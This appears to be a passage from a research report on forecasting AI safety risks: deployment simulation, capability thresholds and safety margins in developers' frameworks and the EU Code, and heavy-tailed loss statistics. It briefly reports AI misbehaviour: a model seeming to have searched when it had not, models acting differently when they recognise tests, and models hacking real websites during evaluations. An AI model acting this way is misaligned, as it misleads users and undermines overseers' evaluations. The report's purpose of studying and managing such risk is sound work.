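In practice, test and deployment queries come from different sources, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They later compared these forecasts with the new model's behavior after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

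Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search in 35 cases per 100,000, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the test system and the live one. The change in users' queries alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5 times. Across all 20 categories of behaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

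Using real conversations also avoids another kind of shift, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A GPT-5.2 classifier labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations as tests, compared with 5% of real ones.

These results are reassuring about ordinary shifts in common behaviours, but they give little information about the tail. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They also warn that old conversations may not test a new model's new abilities. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their one-in-n scores, if n is large enough.

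A developer can allow for some shift by assuming that queries above any high risk level are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in testing. Forecasting for ρ · n queries instead of n then covers the shift, but not the noise in the fitted line. In the earlier example, ρ = 10 raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.04% to 0.3%. It is hard to justify a value of ρ before release.

The extrapolation is hardest to justify when users adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their queries independently, but an attacker can learn from near misses and focus on the queries that come closest to working. In the study by Angell and colleagues, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. Aggregate risk also counts only one output per query, but an attacker with a query that works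 once in 10,000 tries can repeat it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release so that the developer can refit the line as users' queries change.

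## Setting capability thresholds and safety margins

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model. Developers run their full tests for dangerous abilities only at intervals, so capability can cross the threshold between tests. A developer therefore has to act while its models are still some way below the threshold. The size of this margin depends on a forecast of how much capability could grow between tests, and the unlikely, large increases matter most.

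### What developers promise

The frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe margins in words and leave the numbers to judgement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, so staff may already have been using the model for some time by then.

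A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects the rate of progress to double, giving two years' progress in one, and AI assistance plausibly explains the doubling. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold a year, so a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

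Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to describing a margin that a forecaster could calculate. Google sets alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have improved enough to undermine the case for safety. Lighter tests after each round of post-training help Google decide whether a version has improved that much. If progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" looks inadequate, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

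OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, builds in a safety margin through the burden of proof. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model. The rule became relevant in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, after a few days of tests. How cautious the rule is depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule out a capability, which the framework leaves to a "holistic judgment".

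Earlier rules were more mechanical. Anthropic used to retest models after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required no further safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to have notice before one reached a critical level.

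The fourfold rule had one real advantage over a calendar, which is that tests automatically come closer together when progress speeds up. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, but only 3.8 months if the rate of progress doubles. A developer that tests every six months would see effective compute grow threefold between tests at the old rate and ninefold at the new one. But effective compute measures inputs, and a fourfold rise can bring a small gain in a dangerous ability or a very large one.

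### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

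Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, providers divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers have to state its assumptions and uncertainties. They may also use forecasts made jointly with other companies.

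The Code also requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that users get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a provider with a record of underestimates would need a wider margin. Providers describe their margins in a report to the Commission's AI Office, along with the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold.

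A provider updates this report at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, is no riskier than a model already judged safe, or will have a more capable successor within a month. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or the shape of the distribution. A provider could satisfy the wording with a normal or heavy-tailed distribution, provided it justified the choice.

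The Act itself presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This trigger needs no forecast of capability, so a developer can tell in advance whether the duties will apply. However, a fixed number goes out of date. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the trigger within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

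The compute trigger can also miss capable models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the compute to reach the same capability. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers must examine their models closely, but it can't measure how near a model is to a dangerous ability.

### How wide the margin has to be

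Suppose a developer tests every six months and expresses its threshold as a time horizon. No company defines its thresholds this way, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The developer wants to know how much growth to allow for before the next test. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of s doublings, the answer is

allowed growth = 2^( interval / doubling time + q · s )

where q is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with the permitted probability. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, six months brings 1.39 doublings, or growth of 2.6 times. Take s to be half a doubling. Under a normal distribution, a 1% chance of overshoot gives q = 2.33 and allowed growth of 5.9 times. The developer therefore has to act once the horizon reaches about a sixth of the threshold.

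The table compares this with Student-t errors of the same variance and three degrees of freedom. The last two rows also include a 5% chance that capability jumps by two extra doublings before the next test.

| Forecast error | 5% chance of overshoot | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6× | 5.9× | 7.7× |
| Student-t | 4.2× | 6.5× | 20× |
| Normal, with possible jump | 6.5× | 14× | 21× |
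| Student-t, with possible jump | 7.8× | 13× | 28× |

At the 1% standard, the choice between normal and Student-t errors hardly matters, while including a possible jump more than doubles the allowed growth. At 0.1%, using Student-t errors alone has nearly as large an effect as including the jump. A developer that accepts a 1% risk should therefore focus on estimating the chance of a jump. One that insists on 0.1% also has to defend its assumption about the tail, and the available data can't show which assumption is right.

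A jump starts to dominate the allowance once its probability is well above the permitted chance of overshoot. If the jump's probability is 1% instead of 5%, the allowance for a 1% chance of overshoot under normal errors falls from 14 times to 7.3 times. The allowance also depends on the jump's size. The illustrative jump equals almost nine months of ordinary progress. If it were as large as the one at Claude Mythos Preview (about five months' progress) and still had a 5% chance, the allowance would be about 8 times.

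The assumed trend deserves at least as much attention as the tail. With normal errors and a 1% standard, the allowance is 4.3 times using METR's doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, and 9.3 times using its figure of 89 days for the period since 2024. That difference is much larger than the one between 5.9 and 6.5.

Two simplifications make all these figures too small. The calculation treats the developer's latest measurement as exact. If that measurement has an independent error of half a doubling, the allowance under normal errors rises from 5.9 to 8.2 times. The calculation also assumes that the developer can put safeguards in place immediately. If the safeguards take six months to build, the forecast must cover a year instead of six months, and the allowance rises from 5.9 to 15 times, even if the forecast is no less accurate over the longer period. So a developer that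 needs a long time to prepare may gain more from building safeguards early than from improving its statistics.

For a threshold of one working month (167 hours), the developer would have to act at about 28 hours under normal errors and a 1% standard. With the possible jump, it would have to act at about 12 hours, which is what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With Student-t errors and a 0.1% standard, it would have to act at about 8 hours.

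### The AECI slope as an alarm

Anthropic's second test for automated research is a doubling in the rate of progress, which it measures with the AECI. It picks an earlier model as the breakpoint, fits separate lines to its frontier models' scores before and after that model, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

For Mythos Preview, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives ratios of 1.86, 4.28 and 2.00, depending on the breakpoint. The ratio of 2.00 comes from placing the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate rises from 14.8 to 29.6 points a year. Two of the three breakpoints therefore reach the factor of 2 in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and so did not consider the threshold crossed, but *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than for any earlier model.

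A single level shift can produce the same ratio as a lasting acceleration. Suppose the old trend rises 13.6 points a year. After the break, a new frontier model comes out every three months, and each scores 5.8 points above the old trend. The later trend line meets the old one at the breakpoint.

| Time since the break | Ratio after a level shift | Ratio after the slope doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 2.0 |
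| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 2.0 |

At first the level shift looks like the more serious acceleration. The two ratios are equal after six months, and the difference becomes clear only later. A developer could tell the two apart sooner by checking whether the gap above the old trend keeps growing.

The ratio also leaves out some of the best evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Opus 4.7, which scored close to the old trend, did not directly affect the ratio because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. A new model therefore enters the calculation only if it sets a record. Several ordinary models could follow an unusually high score without lowering the ratio.

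Even a correct signal arrives late, because a new model's AECI score reflects the research that went into it and can't show how much the model will speed up later research. Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research as soon as staff begin to use it, and the company finishes a frontier model every four months. The first score to reflect the full effect arrives after four months and the second after eight. By then the company has made progress that would have taken 16 months at the old rate. The policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which could save much of this time, but the slope can't be used to predict a doubling.

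The AECI may also fail to measure the abilities that matter most for research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes Model 2, an internal system the company does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 is only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the general skills that raise an AECI score. If so, a specialised research model could speed up AI development considerably while barely raising the AECI.

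*Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) reports that a score of 85% on the researcher test marks the replacement of researchers, and that observers took a 12.5-point gain over Mythos 5 as a sign of a takeoff in 2027. About two more gains of that size would bring the score to 85%. But Mythos 5 had scored below Mythos Preview. The gain over Mythos Preview is 8 points, and it would take nearly three more gains of that size to reach 85%. A forecast based on a single gain therefore depends on which earlier model is used for comparison, and the next gain may not be the same size.

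In August, Anthropic judged that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval that includes values above and below the doubling threshold. An estimate like this would probably be enough under OpenAI's rule, which treats a threshold as crossed unless that can be ruled out. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether the company observes or expects a doubling, which makes it much easier to interpret the same evidence either way.

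### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Before the AECI slope became so important, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, because Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it surveyed 16 employees.

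METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this survey could not support the conclusion. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short, so it can't establish a 1% standard.

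METR also criticised the survey's wording. Anthropic told employees in the title and opening that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but said that asking only these five to reconsider could bias the result towards low risk. Because of its earlier experiments, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

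Its more basic objection was that progress could speed up dramatically long before AI replaced every researcher, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Showing that full automation is far off therefore doesn't show that dangerous acceleration is far off too. Anthropic's policy now covers this case by treating a doubled rate of progress as a separate way to cross the threshold.

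METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared AECI results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. That is a weakness in a document meant to guide decisions, because a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have evidence from months of public use.

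Anthropic's response dealt with a narrower point. The report had said that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and prepared an updated review that dropped the issue but kept its objections to the survey's answer options and to the neglect of partial automation. METR recommended a larger survey with an option for chances below 1%, and earlier warning indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, and METR wants to limit such powers to redactions in future.

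### What wide margins cost

A wider margin requires safeguards earlier, which is a drawback when the alarm is false, so the widest margin in the table does not suit every developer. At 131 days per doubling, a model typically takes 335 days to grow 5.9-fold and 569 days to grow 20-fold. A developer using the 20-fold margin therefore has to maintain safeguards for almost eight months longer than one using the 5.9-fold margin.

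Most alarms will also look mistaken at the next test. Under a 1% standard, a model that has only just reached the alert level has a 99% chance of still being below the threshold six months later. A safety margin should work this way, but that makes it hard to defend inside a company that has just delayed a release.

A simple rule from inventory planning helps to show what a standard implies. If the costs of acting too early and too late both grow in proportion to the size of the error, the total expected cost is lowest when

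chance of being late = cost of early / (cost of early + cost of late)

A 1% standard is then right if being late is 99 times as bad as being early by the same amount, and a 0.1% standard is right if it is 999 times as bad. Those ratios may be reasonable for a biological weapon but excessive for a minor cyber tool. A developer that uses one margin for every risk is likely to be too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others.

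Repeated false alarms can also lead developers to move their alert thresholds. Google's framework explicitly allows this when a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level. Moving the threshold is sensible when new evidence shows that the old one was too low. But if the only new evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet, the change removes the protection that the margin was supposed to provide.

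The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions.

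Mowshowitz now expects leading developers to ignore or rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. This flexibility avoids some pointless delays, but it makes a carefully calculated margin much less useful to outsiders, who can't tell in advance whether the developer will respect it. A narrow margin that the company reliably follows may provide more protection than a wide one that it abandons the first time an alarm is expensive to heed.

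### Relying less on the forecast

More frequent testing leaves less growth to forecast. Suppose the developer tests every month and divides the 1% risk equally over six months. Under normal errors, the allowed growth falls from 5.9 to 3.2 times. With the same overall risk of a two-doubling jump, it falls from 14 to 6.3 times. Under Student-t errors, it stays at 6.5 times if each month's error is independent, because the benefit of the shorter interval is offset by having six chances of an extreme error instead of one.

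Frequent tests also have to be reliable and closely watched. Mowshowitz points to 141,006 cases in which models had unintended internet access during Anthropic's evaluations, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found the problem only in a later review, prompted by incidents at OpenAI. Running more automated tests could produce more results that nobody examines in time.

A more effective change is to test every new model and wait for the results before anyone uses it for ordinary work. Developers then don't need to forecast how much capability will grow between tests. If the test has an error of half a doubling, the margin at the 1% standard is only 2.2 times under normal errors and 2.5 times under the Student-t. At the 0.1% standard, the margins are 2.9 and 7.7 times. A sudden jump no longer requires a wider margin, because the test should detect it. At 131 days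 per doubling, a two-week wait delays progress by about a tenth of a doubling.

This matters most for automated research, where the harm could begin inside the company. Google's main assessment comes before external release, and OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases. A test before release would come too late to stop a model from speeding up the development of its successor. Waiting before internal use would avoid this problem, if the developer is willing to leave a promising model idle.

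Testing doesn't entirely remove the need for forecasts. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, so security has to be ready before training produces a dangerous version. Better prompts and tools can also improve a model's abilities after the test, which is why OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound. The developer still has to predict these gains, but they are only part of the growth that a six-month forecast has to cover.

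Staged release limits the damage when a test is wrong. The Code of Practice gives the example of opening access to vetted users first and expanding it as evidence accumulates. If the first stage reaches 1% of eventual users, an unnoticed danger has far fewer chances to cause harm, and the developer can withdraw access. But vetted users may not behave like the public, and a small first stage can miss a rare failure. Staged release also doesn't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't take them back.

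## Estimating the chance of very large harm

Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to estimate how much harm to expect. A dangerous ability does damage only if someone misuses it or the model acts on its own, and only if the safeguards then fail and nobody contains the result. To forecast harm directly, a forecaster has to estimate how often harmful incidents happen and how much damage each one does. The damage estimate depends heavily on how thick a tail the forecaster assumes for the distribution of damage.

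### Limits on probability and loss

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such limits. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. A similar rule for AI might allow at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a single incident that costs more than $1 billion.

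California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, specifies how large a catastrophic loss must be but not how probable. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. One developer could take "material" to mean a probability of 1 in 100, and another 1 in 100,000.

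Regulators elsewhere disagree even more widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly chances ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

A regulator can also limit how often losses of each size may occur, using a line on a chart of frequency against severity. Suppose the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the loss grows tenfold. If the losses have a tail index below 1, their actual frequency falls more slowly. A technology that meets the limit at $1 billion will then exceed it at some larger loss.

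Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. They also warn that a strict risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and assuming a thin tail is an easy way to do so.

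### Two distributions that agree on ordinary losses

Suppose half of all damaging AI incidents cost less than $1 million and 95% cost less than $100 million. A lognormal and a Pareto distribution can both match these figures. With x in millions of dollars,

lognormal: P(X > x) = 1 − Φ( ln x / 2.80 )

Pareto: P(X > x) = (0.25/x)^0.5, for x of at least 0.25

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

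| Loss above | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21% | 16% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.16% |

The figures are invented, but analysts do use this method. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a model of an organisation's cyber risk that fits a lognormal to a published median and 95th percentile. The paper acknowledges that this "understates the extreme tail".

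Choosing between the lognormal and the Pareto changes the probability of a $1 billion loss, the threshold in SB 53, by a factor of 2.3, which is probably less than the uncertainty in how often incidents happen. For a $100 billion loss, the factor is about 80. With ten incidents a year, a loss that large should occur about once in 5,100 years under the lognormal and once in 63 years under the Pareto. If the limit for such a loss were a 0.1% chance per year, a company would be within it under the lognormal but over it under the Pareto.

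This Pareto has a tail index of 0.5, so it has no finite mean. The average of past losses is a poor guide to future losses because it typically grows in proportion to the number of losses in the record. The lognormal has a mean of $50 million, but past losses are also a poor guide to it. Incidents above $1 billion account for about 63% of the mean, and a record of 100 incidents has a 50% chance of containing none that large.

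### Losses in fields with longer records

Cyber incidents are probably the closest comparison. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that hit at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims because insured losses don't include the full cost. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fits the data, so incidents ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fits slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues extrapolated with the power law because they wanted a worst case.

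A tail index below 1 for the number of victims doesn't imply a tail index below 1 for financial loss. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If the total loss grew in proportion to the number of victims raised to the power 0.7, the tail index for financial loss would be 1.06, and the mean loss would be finite.

Their extrapolation is also very uncertain. They expect an incident 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach once in 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that figure across 10,000 resampled data sets is 621 years. Averaging return periods also understates the yearly risk. If two equally plausible fits give return periods of 50 and 1,000 years, their average is 525 years, but the average yearly chance is 1.05%, or once in 95 years.

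Other work on financial losses from cyber incidents also suggests an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports estimates below 1 across business sectors. But the evidence for an infinite mean is often weaker than the central estimates suggest. Chen and Wang describe a study of operational losses at banks in which six of eight business lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two of those estimates were significantly below 1.

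Estimates of the chance of a very large pandemic depend on a handful of events. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62. The 95% range for the tail index is roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the data don't rule out a finite mean.

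Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal fits the same data equally well. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, which is typical of lognormal data. Among epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, the chance of more than a billion deaths is about 2.9% under his power-law fit and 0.4% under his lognormal fit.

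The estimates for wars are more precise. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) estimated a tail index of 0.67, with a 95% range of about 0.57 to 0.80, from 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties. Removing up to a tenth of these conflicts at random almost never raised the index above 1. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found an index of 0.53, give or take 0.07, in a different data set of wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

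Clauset's results also show how a heavy tail can hide a change in the underlying risk. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. A model in which the risk never changes produces a period at least that peaceful 62% of the time, so the record doesn't yet establish the lasting shift towards peace that many scholars see in it. The calm would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. Similarly, a few years without an AI disaster would be weak evidence that safeguards had made one less likely.

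None of these tail indices applies directly to AI, but they show that disaster losses appear to have an infinite mean often enough that forecasters need a reason to rule that possibility out.

### What AI incident records can show

Incident records can show that a kind of failure is possible, how it unfolded and what stopped it, but they can't show how often it happens unless someone also counts the uses that caused no harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes insuring AI agents, uses public cyber and software losses to check that its scenarios cover a realistic range, from small customer disputes to billion-dollar payment disruptions. It rightly doesn't use them to estimate how often AI agents will cause losses.

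An estimate of the tail index relies on losses above a high threshold, so leaving out small incidents does little harm. The serious problem is unreported large incidents, which companies have the most reason to keep private. California's SB 53 should help, since it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027, the state will produce an anonymised summary each year. But the law doesn't require reports to include the size of the loss, so the summaries may be of little use for fitting a tail.

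Even a complete record would provide limited evidence about the largest losses. If it held 300 incidents and none had cost more than $1 billion, the chance of such a loss would probably be below 1% per incident. That would be strong evidence against the Pareto in the example, which gives a 1.6% chance, but would not rule out the lognormal, which gives 0.7%. The same test of the Pareto's forecast for losses above $100 billion would take about 1,900 incidents. By the time they had all occurred, many would have come from older models with different abilities and safeguards.

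### Perrier's critical point

With so few data, a forecaster might look for a mechanism that would make AI damage heavy-tailed. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, takes one from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a condition passes a critical point. A control parameter α varies at random around a critical value α_c. Below that value the system is safe. Above it, the system moves to a new state x, which determines the damage Y:

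Y = 0 if α < α_c, and Y = g(x(α)) if α ≥ α_c

Perrier assumes that x follows a power law in the distance past the critical point, d = α − α_c, and concludes that the damage has a Pareto-like tail. This conclusion depends on the direction of the power law, which Perrier does not specify. In the table, k is a positive constant.

| Damage past the critical point | α is normal | α is Pareto with tail index a |
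|---|---|---|
| Unlimited at the critical point, falling as d^(−k) | Pareto tail with index 1/k | Pareto tail with index 1/k |
| Zero at the critical point, growing as d^k | Heavy tail only if k is above 2, and never Pareto | Pareto tail with index a/k |

Perrier's proof assumes the behaviour in the top row but takes its tail formula from the bottom row. The worked example also belongs in the bottom row. It uses the potential V = x³ − αx, whose stable state is x = √(α/3). That state starts at zero and grows continuously, so the system doesn't jump to a distant state when α passes zero. If damage is proportional to x², it is also proportional to d, so a normally distributed α produces thin-tailed damage. The tail would be heavy only if damage grew faster than the fourth power of x.

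In the model, damage requires crossing the critical point, so the chance of crossing is an upper limit on the chance of damage of any size. This limit holds without any assumption about tails. A developer who could identify α would have good reason to keep it well below α_c.

Nobody has identified such a parameter for AI. Perrier suggests computing power, the degree of agency or the strength of attacks, and acknowledges that the question is open. Developers choose their computing power deliberately, so treating it as random noise is hard to justify. Abrupt gains in ability do occur in some training experiments, but they end at a higher, limited score. Damage also seems unlikely to be unlimited just past the critical point and smaller further on.

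A simpler mechanism seems more plausible. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains that a thin-tailed amount of exponential growth can produce an outcome with no finite mean. Suppose an automated cyberattack keeps doubling its damage, and defenders have the same chance c of stopping it during each doubling. Its final damage then has

tail index = −log₂(1 − c)

With c at 75%, the index is 2. At 50% it is 1, and the mean is infinite. At 30% it is 0.51, close to the Pareto in the example. These figures hold only if c stays constant as the attack grows, and often it won't. Henderson and colleagues describe how companies switched off their computers as news of the NotPetya attack spread, and a response that strengthens with the damage makes the tail thinner. AI could lower c by helping attackers spread faster, or raise it by helping defenders react sooner.

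### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that deep uncertainty can make the expected loss unbounded even if the underlying randomness is normal. If the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with unknown variance, an analyst who estimates the variance from limited data should forecast with a Student-t distribution.

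Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), where c is now the level of consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much after a 99.99% fall in consumption as after a 99% fall. Far out in the tail of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the deeper fall is only about eight times less likely. The value grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost anything to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

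William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions. The value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the chance of near-zero consumption must fall slowly enough. Society must also be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. If consumption has a floor, or people put a finite value on survival, the expected loss is finite.

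Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Weitzman accepted that the analysis needs a bound, but stressed that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. Nordhaus's criticism does not refute that weaker claim, which also applies to AI, since the worst imaginable loss is finite but nobody knows how much probability to give it. The condition about learning is harder to judge for AI. If damage grows through a series of increasingly serious incidents, governments and developers can respond, as they can with a warming climate, but a sudden loss of control would leave them much less time.

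### Decisions without a reliable average

Percentiles and exceedance probabilities can still be used in cases where the mean is unusable. Chen and Wang note that the loss at a given percentile is always finite, while the average loss beyond it, which financial regulators also use, can be infinite. In the example, the 99th percentile is about $670 million under the lognormal and $2.5 billion under the Pareto. The difference is less than a factor of 4, which is close enough for many decisions.

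Another approach is to put a ceiling on the loss. Cirillo and Taleb did this for wars and pandemics, since neither can kill more people than are alive. They converted each death toll y with

z = L − H · ln[ (H − y)/(H − L) ]

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population. The conversion barely changes tolls far below H but removes the upper limit, so they could fit a heavy tail to z and then convert back. For wars above their threshold, this gave a mean of about 37 million deaths, scaled to today's population, roughly twice the average in the record. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the mean by only 9%. The estimate still depends on the fitted tail, but it is finite and its ceiling has a clear justification.

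A contract can cap financial losses. The table gives an insurer's expected payment per incident if it covers losses in the example up to a fixed limit.

| Limit per incident | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $25 million | $31 million |
| $100 billion | $48 million | $316 million |
| $100 trillion | $50 million | $10 billion |

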